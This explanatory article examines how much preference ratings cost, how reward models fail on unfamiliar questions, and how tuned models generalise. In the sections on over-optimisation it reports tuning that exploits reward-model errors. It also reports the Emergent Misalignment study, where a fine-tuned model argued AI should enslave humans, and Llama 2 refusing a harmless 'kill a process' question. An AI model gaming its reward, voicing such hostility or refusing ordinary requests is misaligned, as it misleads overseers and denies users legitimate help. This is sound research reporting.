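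*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) is near the low end of the price range. Its team of fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents per pair. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports 6.3 yuan, a little under a dollar, for three people to judge one pair. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates 67 cents for a task with 304 words of text, based on Google Cloud's annotation price of 11 cents per 50 words.

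With that last method, the cost depends a lot on length. An average HelpSteer3 comparison has about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, counting the conversation so far and both answers. At the same price per word, one rater would cost about $2.20 per comparison. NVIDIA's team had three to five raters for each, which brings the total to between $6.60 and $11.

The most recent estimate, from *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), is $1.30 to $1.55 per sample from crowd workers, compared with one or two cents for a comparison made by machine. They divided what an earlier project had paid its crowd workers, at least $60,000, by the number of samples it produced. They describe the result as the cost of commissioning similar data now. It covers the raters' labour but leaves out recruitment, training and checking.

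Llama 2 is the best-documented case of buying rater comparisons on a large scale. Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, adding raters as it went. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) cites an estimate from the newsletter Interconnects that the comparisons cost around $8 million, which would be at most about $8 each.

Meta also got less from each comparison as the work went on. Raters increasingly reported that the two answers were about equally good, because the model that wrote them had improved. These mildly diminishing returns give a company a reason to move its spending from common questions to rarer ones, where the model's answers still differ in quality.

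### Why rare questions cost more

Rare questions often need raters with expertise that few people have. Almost anyone can say which of two birthday poems is better, but choosing between two readings of a clause in a shipping contract takes a lawyer. Anthropic's June report estimates the years of education needed to understand a prompt. In conversations asking for help with an academic paper, the average was more than 16 years, and 15% were at doctoral level or above.

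Data companies have changed whom they hire accordingly. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's raters partly for agreement with its researchers. HelpSteer3's raters needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency to judge other languages. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes firms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier recruiting lawyers, investment bankers, programmers and journalists, sometimes for $150 an hour or more.

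Advertised pay varies widely even within a profession. *The AI Training Rate Card*, published by AITraining.jobs, a job board that tracks AI training firms, gives the median hourly pay each firm advertised in the four weeks to 4 December 2026. For medicine and nursing it ranged from $37 at Invisible to $180 at Handshake AI, for law from $20 to $141, and for software from $30 to $110. Across law, medicine and finance together, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 to people in the United States and Volga Partners $24. People may earn more or less than the advertised rates, and some of the gap reflects different work under the same label. For mathematics and science, the median over all firms hiring in the United States was $90.

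At the other end are the 160 US data workers surveyed in Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, who reported a median wage of $15 an hour. The survey includes people who rate search results and do other data work, not only preference raters, but two of its findings bear directly on the quality of ratings. Among workers whose tasks came with an expected completion time, more than half felt it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of all respondents said they were regularly given tasks without adequate training. A rater short of time and training can still give a quick, sensible-sounding judgment on a familiar question, but when the question is unfamiliar, it is natural to pick the answer that looks better.

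Expert ratings also take longer. Just reading an average HelpSteer3 comparison takes four minutes at 250 words a minute. NVIDIA's team also encouraged raters to check claims on the web, forbade them to use language models, and asked for a written reason of one or two sentences. An obscure fact can take much longer to check than a well-known one, and there may be no source for it.

The third reason is that raters disagree, and harder questions need many more raters to settle. If each rater independently picks the better answer 75% of the time, the majority of three raters is right 84% of the time. If the question is harder and each rater is right only 60% of the time, it takes about 25 raters to reach the same accuracy.

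It is hard to tell from the published data how much more raters disagree on rare questions. In HelpSteer3, agreement was nearly the same for science, code and general questions, and slightly lower for questions in other languages. But NVIDIA's team measured agreement after filtering the data. For each comparison, they kept the three judgements that agreed best, and they dropped the comparison if even these were too far apart or if any rater had found both answers invalid. This is a sensible way to get a consistent dataset, but it removes the questions on which qualified people disagreed. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists it as an open question whether to treat disagreement as noise or information.

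Paying people doesn't guarantee good data. Banerjee and colleagues found that models trained on one widely used set of human data did much worse than models trained on another, and the gap remained after they restricted the subjects and removed duplicates.

### How many people do this work

Chollet gave no source for his estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 full-time annotators, but later figures suggest the order of magnitude was right. NVIDIA alone used over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions for HelpSteer3, but each made only about 20 to 30 of the judgements behind its 40,476 comparisons.

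Mercor, which sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $1.5 billion a year from one firm, before its own margin. The average is only about $133 a day per contractor, so most must be working part time. At an average of $90 an hour, the money would pay for about 5,600 people working eight-hour days, and at $50 an hour about 10,000. It covers writing tasks, model answers and marking criteria as well as comparing answers.

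### The price of going from 80% to 90%

In the Zipf example, raising coverage from 80% to 90% means rating another 105 million kinds of question. With one comparison for each kind, at the $1.30 per comparison that Banerjee and colleagues use, this would cost $136 million. The first 80% would cost $18 million, and the last 10% would cost $1.1 billion.

For rare questions, $1.30 per comparison is surely too low. If three experts paid $90 an hour each need five minutes, a comparison costs $22.50. The same step then costs $2.4 billion and takes 26 million hours, or a year's work for about 13,000 people. If each expert needed half an hour to check the facts, the step would cost $14 billion.

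The result depends even more on how quickly kinds of question become rare, which the exponent in Zipf's law sets. An exponent of 1 is only a convenient assumption. The table shows the results for slightly different exponents, still with a billion kinds of question.

| Exponent | Kinds covering 80% | Kinds covering 90% | Cost of the step at $1.30 | Cost of the step at $22.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
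| 1.2 | 1,400 | 31,000 | $39,000 | $680,000 |
| 1.0 | 14 million | 119 million | $136 million | $2.4 billion |
| 0.8 | 333 million | 595 million | $340 million | $5.9 billion |

With an exponent of 1.2, a university department could pay for the step. With an exponent of 1, it would cost less than Mercor pays its contractors in two years, a large sum but one the industry could afford. With 0.8, even the first 80% would cost $7.5 billion at expert prices. LeCun's remark that covering more questions becomes "ridiculously expensive" is therefore true for only some plausible tails.

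One comparison per kind of question may also be too few. Banerjee and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on human comparisons of summaries. Before this training, a judge model preferred its summaries to the reference ones 41% of the time. After 230 comparisons, which cost $300, the rate had fallen to 20%, and it took about 6,000 comparisons, or $7,800, to bring it back to its starting level. Two other models, which could barely summarise before training, did not get worse first. If every kind of question needed thousands of comparisons, no company could afford to cover the tail under any of these exponents. But if one comparison improved the answers to a thousand related kinds, the $2.4 billion would fall to $2.4 million.

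## Does the reward model judge unfamiliar questions well?

Companies cannot afford ratings for every rare question, but a reward model can score answers that no rater has seen, and it scores nearly all the answers produced during tuning. For NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade recipe, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on 82,000 pairs of answers, then ran about 800 steps of reinforcement learning with 128 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. No person judged any of the resulting answers, which numbered roughly 800,000. The effect of human feedback on unrated questions therefore depends first on whether the reward model's scores still match people's judgement outside its training data.

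An answer can fall outside that data in two ways. The prompt may be of a kind that no rater saw, such as a question about Kazakh inheritance law. Or the prompt may be ordinary, but the answer may be unlike any that raters compared. Developers can keep unfamiliar prompts out of the tuning stage, but not unfamiliar answers, because tuning changes what the language model writes. For example, a reward model may have learned from pairs in which one answer was clear and the other muddled. After the language model has been tuned for a while, the reward model has to choose between two polished answers that differ in a single fact.

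### Accuracy outside the training data

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured the two effects separately. They took a public reward model and a set of English summaries that people had compared. The prompt was the text to summarise, and the answer was the summary. They machine-translated the prompts, the answers or both into French, Spanish and German, and counted how often the reward model still gave the higher score to the summary people preferred.

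| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Random guessing would score 50%, so translating the answers removes nearly a third of the reward model's advantage over guessing, and translating the prompts removes less than a tenth. Clumsy translation may explain some of the loss, since it can make a good summary harder to tell from a bad one.

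The small effect of unfamiliar prompts is only weak evidence that the reward model judges unfamiliar questions well. In another test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted and replaced words at random, and accuracy fell less than they expected even when the prompt was completely random. If a reward model doesn't need a readable prompt, it is judging mainly by the answer. This may work for summaries, because a clear and well-organised summary is often the better one, but it doesn't work when the question is who built the Statue of Liberty. "Bartholdi" and "Eiffel" are equally well written, so the quality of the writing can't show which is correct.

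In the same test, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence on lightly altered answers. On badly garbled answers, its confidence fell too and matched its accuracy again. The reward model was thus most overconfident about answers only slightly unlike its training data, which are the answers that tuning produces first.

This was one small reward model and one task. Later work has mostly tested reward models on preference collections other than the ones they were trained on. In a typical example, the 2026 paper *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* trained reward models on three collections and tested each model on all three. In most cases, the model that did best on a collection was the one trained on it. In their 2025 survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that many reward models get worse when the subject,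 the difficulty or the format of the reasoning changes.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined a harder case, in which a small reward model labels the training data for a larger one. The larger model often beat the small one on the collection both had learned from, but its lead did not reliably carry over to other collections. In one run, the lead was 1.48 points on the original collection of harmlessness comparisons and 0.52 on another. The researchers then added a training penalty that grew as the larger model's internal representations drifted from those it had after pretraining. This raised the lead from 0.60 to 4.41 points for a model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data, though with some other pairs of collections the larger model still did worse than the small one. If the penalty works for the reason they suggest, part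 of the failure comes from training that overwrites useful general features, and a company could reduce it without buying more ratings.

However, a reward model can lose accuracy on a new collection simply because that collection's judges had different preferences. Judges across the collections ranged from GPT-4 to crowd workers and specialists.

*RMGAP* avoids this problem by putting what the user wants into the prompt. Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four answers in different styles to each of 1,097 requests, and then rewrite the request to suit each answer. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who asks for the precise legal meaning, while a long, chatty one suits a workshop for teenagers. The best scores among 24 reward models were 69.97% for ranking the suitable answer above an unsuitable one (guessing would give 50%) and 49.27% for ranking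 it first of four (guessing would give 25%). These figures do not measure performance on rare questions, because the requests are about common subjects. But they show that even on common subjects, reward models often fail to favor the answer that suits the prompt, which is consistent with the insensitivity to prompts that LeVine and colleagues found.

DPO has no separate reward model, but the tuned language model's own probabilities serve as an implicit one. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and ordinary reward models on the same data, starting from six different language models. The implicit reward models did worse than the ordinary ones when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, but about as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or programming. The researchers' explanation for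 the first result is that raising the implicit reward of one answer doesn't necessarily raise that of another with the same meaning in different words, and can even lower it.

Such errors often made training unstable or caused it to collapse when Wang and colleagues included prompts unlike those in the reward model's data. In early experiments, keeping mathematics prompts in this stage lowered the score on AIME 2025, a test made from competition problems, by 2%. Large reward models handled unfamiliar answers better, so the team used one with 72 billion parameters. They also took all the tuning prompts from the reward model's data and removed those on mathematics and competitive programming. This keeps training stable, but it also means that the reward model never scores answers to questions outside the rated collections.

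### How tuning magnifies a scoring error

A wrong score matters because tuning acts on it. Suppose that the reference model gives a good answer to some question 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, and that the reward model mistakenly scores the bad answer one point higher. In the exact solution to the tuning objective, the odds of the bad answer are multiplied by

exp(1 / β)

With β = 0.5 this is e², or about 7.4. The odds of the bad answer rise from 1:9 to 7.4:9, and its probability rises from 10% to 45%. If the reward model had instead scored the good answer one point higher, the odds of the bad answer would have been divided by 7.4, and its probability would have fallen to 1.5%.

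The table gives the bad answer's probability after tuning, for larger errors and for answers that start out rarer, again with β = 0.5.

| Error in the score | Starting at 10% | Starting at 1% | Starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 45% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 2 points | 86% | 36% | 5% |
| 4 points | 99.7% | 97% | 75% |

The last cell shows why a low average error is not enough. If the reference model gives an answer once in 1,000 tries and the reward model overrates it by four points, that answer adds only 0.004 points to the average error over the reference model's answers. A test on a few hundred sampled answers would probably miss it. Yet after tuning, the tuned model gives this answer three times out of four. A real run may stop before that point or never produce the rare answer, but longer tuning makes the answer more likely to appear and be rewarded.

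Fluri and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in general. *CriticHack* (2026) summarises their result as showing that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation, where regret is how far the tuned model falls short of the best it could have done. The error is an average over the answers in a dataset, but tuning moves the model towards the highest-scoring answers, however rare they were in that dataset.

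Averaging over all questions can hide errors on rare ones too. Suppose rare questions make up 5% of a test, and a reward model is right 75% of the time on common questions but only 50% of the time on rare ones, which is no better than guessing. Its overall accuracy is 73.75%, and few people would notice the difference from 75%. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of a driving model that learns to imitate people. Its average error may fall because it predicts routine manoeuvres better, even as it responds less safely to rare hazards.

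Accuracy on a fixed test is a useful but incomplete guide to choosing a reward model. Wang and colleagues used RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, and found that reward models with low scores usually produced poor language models, but the one with the highest score did not always produce the best. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work on reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. On validation tests, these models consistently beat versions that give only the verdict, but their lead shrank, and often reversed, once researchers tuned a language model against them.

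NVIDIA's results also show that training with one reward model can improve a language model on one test and worsen it on another. RLHF raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, from 71.7% to 89.9%. But the model's score on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey literal instructions such as word limits, fell from 66.3% to 45.5%. Wang and colleagues think this happened partly because the reward model favours qualities people like even when they conflict with the literal instruction. After RLHF, they added a stage in which a program checks whether answers follow the instructions.

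### Too much tuning against an imperfect score

If the reward model is partly right, tuning should help at first and do harm later, once the language model has made the real improvements and can raise its score further only by exploiting the reward model's errors. Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model earns higher scores from the reward model even on new prompts, while its answers become less useful. For instance, it may repeat rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

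*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first systematic account of the effect. Measuring it with people would have required new ratings at every stage of tuning, so the researchers replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then tuned language models against the proxy and scored the answers with the gold model.

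The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d × (a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at ln d = a/b − 1. The gold score returns to its starting value at ln d = a/b, where d is e times as large as at the peak and the divergence e² times as large. According to this formula, then, a company that lets its model drift 7.4 times as far as the best stopping point loses everything that tuning had gained.

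Larger language models started out better and gained less from tuning, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller models. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. In this experiment, the penalty was useful only for limiting how far the model moved, which stopping earlier also does. Lambert, however, writes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance.

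A gold reward model only stands in for human judgment, and a proxy that learned from it may share its errors. In 2022, Anthropic researchers came closer to the real problem by using human comparisons, which they split in half to fit two reward models. Lambert reports that when they tuned a language model against one, its gains stopped carrying over to the other after about 150,000 training samples. Even this test can reveal only errors that the two reward models do not share. Both may be wrong in the same way about a kind of question that no rater in either half saw.

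The pattern also appears without a learned reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026), the reward comes from marking answers against a written list of criteria. In a run on medical questions, the proxy and gold scores rose together for about 240 steps, until the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then declined while the proxy kept rising to 72%, and by step 600 the model was worse than at step 240. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The damage was greatest on test questions unlike those used in training. DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the formula above to DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

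But distance from the training data is an imperfect warning sign. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compares language models tuned by DPO with different values of β. At higher values, the answers were closer to the reward models' training data, but the reward models disagreed more about how to score them. The paper suggests that the answers had become very similar and clustered in a region where the reward models differed. A developer who checks only whether answers resemble the training data would miss this disagreement.

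Tuning can still improve a model overall. People preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 by a wide margin, and the gold scores rise before they fall. But the best point to stop depends on the average score over the tuning prompts. If the reward model is wrong about a question from the start, every step of tuning may make the model's answer worse, even while the average is still rising.

### What fresh comparisons repair

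Companies that tune a model in rounds can limit over-optimisation by collecting comparisons of the tuned model's new answers. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, worked out how much this should help. Their analysis uses a number, C, to measure how poorly the starting model's answers cover the ones it should give. C is large when good answers seldom turn up, because few comparisons then include them.

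A developer who collects all the comparisons from the starting model needs a number of them proportional to

C / ε²

to bring the error in the tuned model down to ε. A developer who collects fresh comparisons after each update needs a number proportional to

C × ln(1/ε)

For an error of 0.01, 1/ε² is 10,000 and ln(1/ε) is 4.6. This shows how differently the two quantities grow, but the formulas leave out constant factors, so the ratio doesn't predict the actual reduction. The advantage builds up because each update makes good answers more common in the next batch, which makes the next comparisons more informative and the next update more accurate. DPO with fresh answers also did better in experiments than DPO with a fixed set.

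This remedy works on unfamiliar answers but not on unfamiliar prompts. Kim and colleagues assume that prompts come from the same distribution in every round, and ten rounds of comparing new answers about birthday poems would add no information about how to judge answers about shipping contracts. They also assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The first batch must also be large enough to make up for poor coverage at the start, and C can be enormous when the starting model almost never gives a good answer. This is probably the case for many rare factual questions, because the model has seen the relevant fact only a few times or not at all.

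The choice of comparisons a company buys therefore matters as well as the number. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reports on reward models trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four collections and tested on the same set of UltraFeedback comparisons. Their accuracy depended on how clearly they separated better answers from worse ones and how well the training comparisons covered those in the test. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the amount of preference data and the distance a model moves during tuning as two separate budgets. Gao and colleagues took the proxy reward model as given, but a developer has to decide how much tuning a particular set of comparisons can support.

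### Rare questions that raters misjudge

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) considers questions that raters see but judge unreliably, rather than questions that lack ratings. These hard questions make up a share α of all questions, and ε measures the bias of the feedback on them. In the abstract, Gaikwad claims to prove that any learning method needs "exponentially many samples", exp(nαε²), to distinguish two reward functions that differ only on the hard questions. If this were right, even a very large budget might not be enough to correct errors on rare questions.

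A standard calculation gives a much smaller number. Suppose that the two reward functions disagree about which of two answers is better on the hard questions, and that each rater picks the better one with probability ½ + ε. With ε = 0.1, raters are right 60% of the time. About 1/ε² labels, or 100, are then enough, because the majority of 100 such labels is right about 98% of the time. If one question in 1,000 is hard, so that α = 0.001, a random sample needs about

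1 / (αε²) = 100,000

labels to include 100 on hard questions. At $1.30 each they would cost $130,000. If someone could pick out the hard questions beforehand, 100 labels would do, and even at $22.50 each they would cost only $2,250. Questions ten times as rare need ten times as many random labels, which is expensive but far from exponential.

Gaikwad's own theorem agrees with this calculation and not with the abstract. It states that a learner's shortfall is at least

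(γ / 4) × exp(−nακ)

where n is the number of labels, γ measures how much is at stake on the hard questions, and κ is about 8ε². Because of the minus sign, this minimum shortfall shrinks exponentially as labels accumulate. In the example, 100,000 labels reduce it by a factor of about 3,300. The abstract's formula also has n in the exponent, but n is the number of labels the learner already has, so it can't determine how many the learner needs.

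The paper's second theorem concerns a learner with a device that flags hard questions. In the example, the learner must look through about 230,000 questions to cut the shortfall to 1% of γ, but only about 230 of them need a rating. The flag reduces the number of ratings needed, but the learner still has to encounter the rare questions.

Gaikwad's definition of biased feedback has a further problem. It involves two possible worlds in which different answers are better. Raters favour the truly better answer with probability ½ + ε in the first world and ½ − ε in the second. Suppose ε is 0.1, and the better answer is A in the first world and B in the second. Raters then choose A 60% of the time in both worlds, because in the second they choose B only 40% of the time. The labels look the same, so no number of them can reveal which world is the real one, even with a perfect flag. The proofs assume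 instead that the labels differ, which describes raters who are often wrong but right on average.

Both situations occur in practice. If raters are each right 60% of the time about a difficult contract clause, the majority will almost certainly be right once there are enough of them. But if most raters share a misconception, more labels from the same people only make the reward model favor the wrong answer more strongly. The company then needs a better-informed judge or a reliable source to check against.

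Even the favourable calculation understates how many labels the rare, hard questions need. It applies only if a single error affects all of them, so that labels on any of them help to correct it. A thousand unrelated errors would each need their own 100 labels. Someone must also be able to tell afterwards which labels belong to the hard questions. If those labels stay mixed with others that carry no information about the error, a simple majority vote needs about 1/(α²ε²) labels, or 100 million.

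Much therefore depends on finding the hard questions. Gaikwad suggests training two reward models on separate data and flagging the questions on which they disagree. LeVine and colleagues tried a simpler detector that uses only the size of the reward model's scores. Given one English and one translated prompt, it would rank the translated one as less familiar 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For answers, it would do so 73% of the time. An imperfect detector can still be useful. Suppose one flags 90% of the hard questions and 5% of the others. If one question in 1,000 is hard, fewer than 2% of the flagged questions would be hard, but that is still about 18 times the share in a random sample. The learner would need about 5,650 labels instead of 100,000.

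A circuit is a group of units in a neural network that work together on some task. In *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, Liu (2025) hypothesizes that reward models have particular circuits for rare cases, that these circuits get too little training, and that tuning exploits their errors. Liu proposes that developers find these circuits by comparing the network's activity on rare and common prompts, then create training examples that activate the weakest ones.

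This is a position paper with no experiments. Its main support is earlier work by Liu and others on how language models process rare tokens, but a question can be rare without containing rare tokens, such as one about an obscure medieval charter asked entirely in common words. Liu also states an upper limit on the error for rare cases, which rises with the number of special circuits and falls with the number of rare training examples, and concludes that more such circuits mean more error. This does not follow, because the actual error may be far below the limit. The hypothesis can at least be tested by disabling the supposed circuits, which should change the reward model's scores much more on rare prompts than on common ones.

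## What does the tuned model do on questions unlike its training?

A reward model that misjudges unfamiliar answers can teach a language model bad habits, but only experiments can show how much harm this does. For example, tuning a model on birthday poems may improve its answers about shipping contracts, make them worse or have no effect on them.

If tuning works like LeCun's lookup table, it improves answers only to prompts close to the rated ones. If it works like Chollet's interpolating database, the benefit fades as prompts become less familiar. If it generalises broadly, answers to unfamiliar prompts should improve about as much as answers to familiar ones.

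These predictions are about how tuning changes a model, so testing them requires comparing the same model before and after tuning. The invented figures below, for the share of good answers, illustrate why.

| | Common questions | Rare questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60% | 40% |
| After tuning, if it works like a lookup table | 80% | 40% |
| After tuning, if it generalises broadly | 80% | 60% |

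In the last row, the model is still 20 points worse on rare questions than on common ones, even though tuning helped equally on both. Someone who tested only the tuned model might blame the ratings for a gap that existed before tuning.

### The same model with and without ratings

Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time on prompts from customers who had supplied none of the training data. However, these customers wanted much the same things as the customers who had. Computer code and languages other than English are a harder test, because both were very rare in the tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues found that the tuned model could summarise code and answer questions about it. It also sometimes followed instructions in other languages, though it often replied in English.

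Plain GPT-3 could do these things too, but it needed more careful prompting. This suggests that tuning taught the model to treat a prompt as an instruction, and that this carried over to subjects it knew from pretraining. The researchers tried examples by hand and gave no scores, so the result doesn't show how often the tuned model succeeds.

In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took two Llama 3 models that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and tuned them on preferences for 120,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. A large reward model supplied the preferences in place of human raters. It then compared the tuned models' answers with those of the starting models on 1,024 new prompts from the same collection and on 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a test set that draws on other sources. A win rate of 50% would mean that tuning had made no difference.

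| Model and tuning method | Win rate, same collection | Win rate, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, DPO | 70.5% | 71.6% |
| 8 billion, KTO (a relative of DPO) | 65.8% | 62.8% |
| 70 billion, DPO | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| 70 billion, SimPO (another relative) | 79.6% | 77.0% |
| 70 billion, fresh answers scored by the judge itself | 85.7% | 85.5% |
| 70 billion, fresh answers scored by a learned copy of the judge | 52.9% | 52.2% |

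Nearly all of the benefit carried over to unfamiliar prompts, whereas a lookup table should score about 50% throughout the last column. Most of the gain disappeared, even on the familiar kind of prompt, when the team fitted a new reward model to the judge's choices and tuned against that (bottom row), as a company with only human comparisons would have to do. In this experiment, errors in the reward model reduced the gain far more than a change of prompts did.

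The prompts used for training still had some effect. An 8-billion-parameter model did better on LMSYS prompts after training on prompts from that collection than after training on machine-written ones. AlpacaEval also consists largely of ordinary requests, so these results provide little evidence about rare questions, such as those on Kazakh inheritance law. The same judge supplied the training preferences and scored the final answers, so any flawed preferences the models learned from it would raise their win rates.

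Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning alone. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 examples. They then applied RLHF to a copy, with a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. They tested both versions on unfamiliar material, news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They ran a similar comparison on general instructions, using models that another project had released. For unfamiliar instructions, they used AlpacaEval and a set of requests with several steps that build on one another. GPT-4 judged the answers, after a check that its choices were a good proxy for people's.

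The RLHF models did better on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and their advantage in generalising was clearest where the inputs differed most from the training data. A lookup table's advantage should instead vanish as inputs become less familiar. The results were less clear-cut when Kirk and colleagues measured how far each model's score fell from the familiar to the unfamiliar tests. The comparison also doesn't show that ratings are better value for money than example answers, because the RLHF models were trained on both.

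Supervised fine-tuning may generalise well with better data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks once the training prompts varied. When every training prompt used the same instructions, models relied on surface features of the wording. Varying the prompts largely fixed this, and training examples with step-by-step reasoning helped models with harder versions of the tasks.

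*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) gives a mathematical condition for this, in a simplified model where each type of question has K correct methods of solution. Supervised fine-tuning carries over to unfamiliar prompts that call for a particular method if the method's share of the training answers is at least

1 / log K

The error then shrinks in proportion to 1/K³. With 1,000 methods and natural logarithms, the required share is 14%, so at most six methods can reach it. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. Still, it is consistent with the worry that example answers mainly teach whatever the examples contain most often. In the same model, reinforcement learning rewards every correct answer equally and leads to balanced use of the methods.

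RLHF doesn't reward all correct answers equally, and it makes answers more alike. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 inputs and compared their wording, meaning and logical content. RLHF substantially reduced the variety among answers to the same input, and on some measures it also made answers to different inputs more similar.

This loss can matter for rare questions when a system generates many candidate answers and picks the best. Suppose a model gives an unusual but correct answer 5% of the time. The chance that it appears at least once in 16 tries is 56%. If tuning cuts the rate to 0.5%, that chance falls to 8%, and even a perfect judge can't pick the answer when it isn't among the candidates.

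But models can generalise without this loss of variety. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for novelty to the tuning procedure. The researchers trained three models on UltraFeedback and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of questions from outside that data. All three gave more varied answers than ordinary RLHF models, and GPT-4 also rated them higher.

### When the wrong habit carries over

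Habits learned in training can carry over to new questions and make the answers worse. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives the example of the first Llama 2 chat model, which refused on ethical grounds to answer "How to kill a process?" In computing, killing a process means stopping a running program. Training had made the model cautious about violence, and it applied the same caution to a harmless technical question. Meta's safety training for Llama 2 used both example answers and ratings, so we can't tell how much each contributed to this failure.

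In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to security flaws. About 20% of its answers were hostile to people's interests, including some in which it argued that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. When the researchers instead used training requests that asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the hostile answers disappeared, even though the code was the same.

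This experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure the effect of tuning on ratings. But it shows that a few thousand examples of one narrow task can change how a model answers different kinds of questions. A company that adds data to fix one kind of answer therefore has to check whether it has made others worse. That check would be unnecessary if tuning worked like editing a lookup table, where each fix changes only one entry.

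### Common and rare versions of the same task

Finished models can nevertheless do very badly on rare tasks. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on pairs of tasks that are about equally complex, where one is common in web text and the other rare. These are some of GPT-4's scores:

| Task | Common version | Score | Rare version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
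| Decode a Caesar cipher | shift of 3 | 76% | shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form a word from a list of words | from their first letters | 76% | from their second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula to a number | multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Put English into a secret language | Pig Latin, with the ending "-ay" | 39% | an invented version, with "-uv" | 13% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the rare one has no special use. The Caesar cipher results support most of what Chollet said about ciphers a year later. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common on the web, and fewer than 3% with any other shift. Its wrong answers could still be good English. Asked to decode a remark about something not being planned from the beginning, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

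Accuracy depended on how rare the correct answer was, as well as how rare the task was. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages encoded with a shift of 13 when the hidden text was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was a jumble of words. A program that applied the shift rule would do equally well on both.

These tests don't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning. McCoy and colleagues attribute the pattern to next-word prediction and left the effects of later training for future work. Their explanation is plausible because raters are unlikely to have compared many answers about Caesar ciphers with any shift, so limited ratings don't explain why GPT-4 could manage a shift of 3 but not 2. The frequency of each shift in web text explains the difference, at least roughly. GPT-4's scores on variants of Pig Latin also rose with their frequency on the web, from 23% to 42%, even though the variants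 differ only in the ending they add to words that begin with a vowel.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It scored about equally on the common and rare versions. For instance, it scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters.

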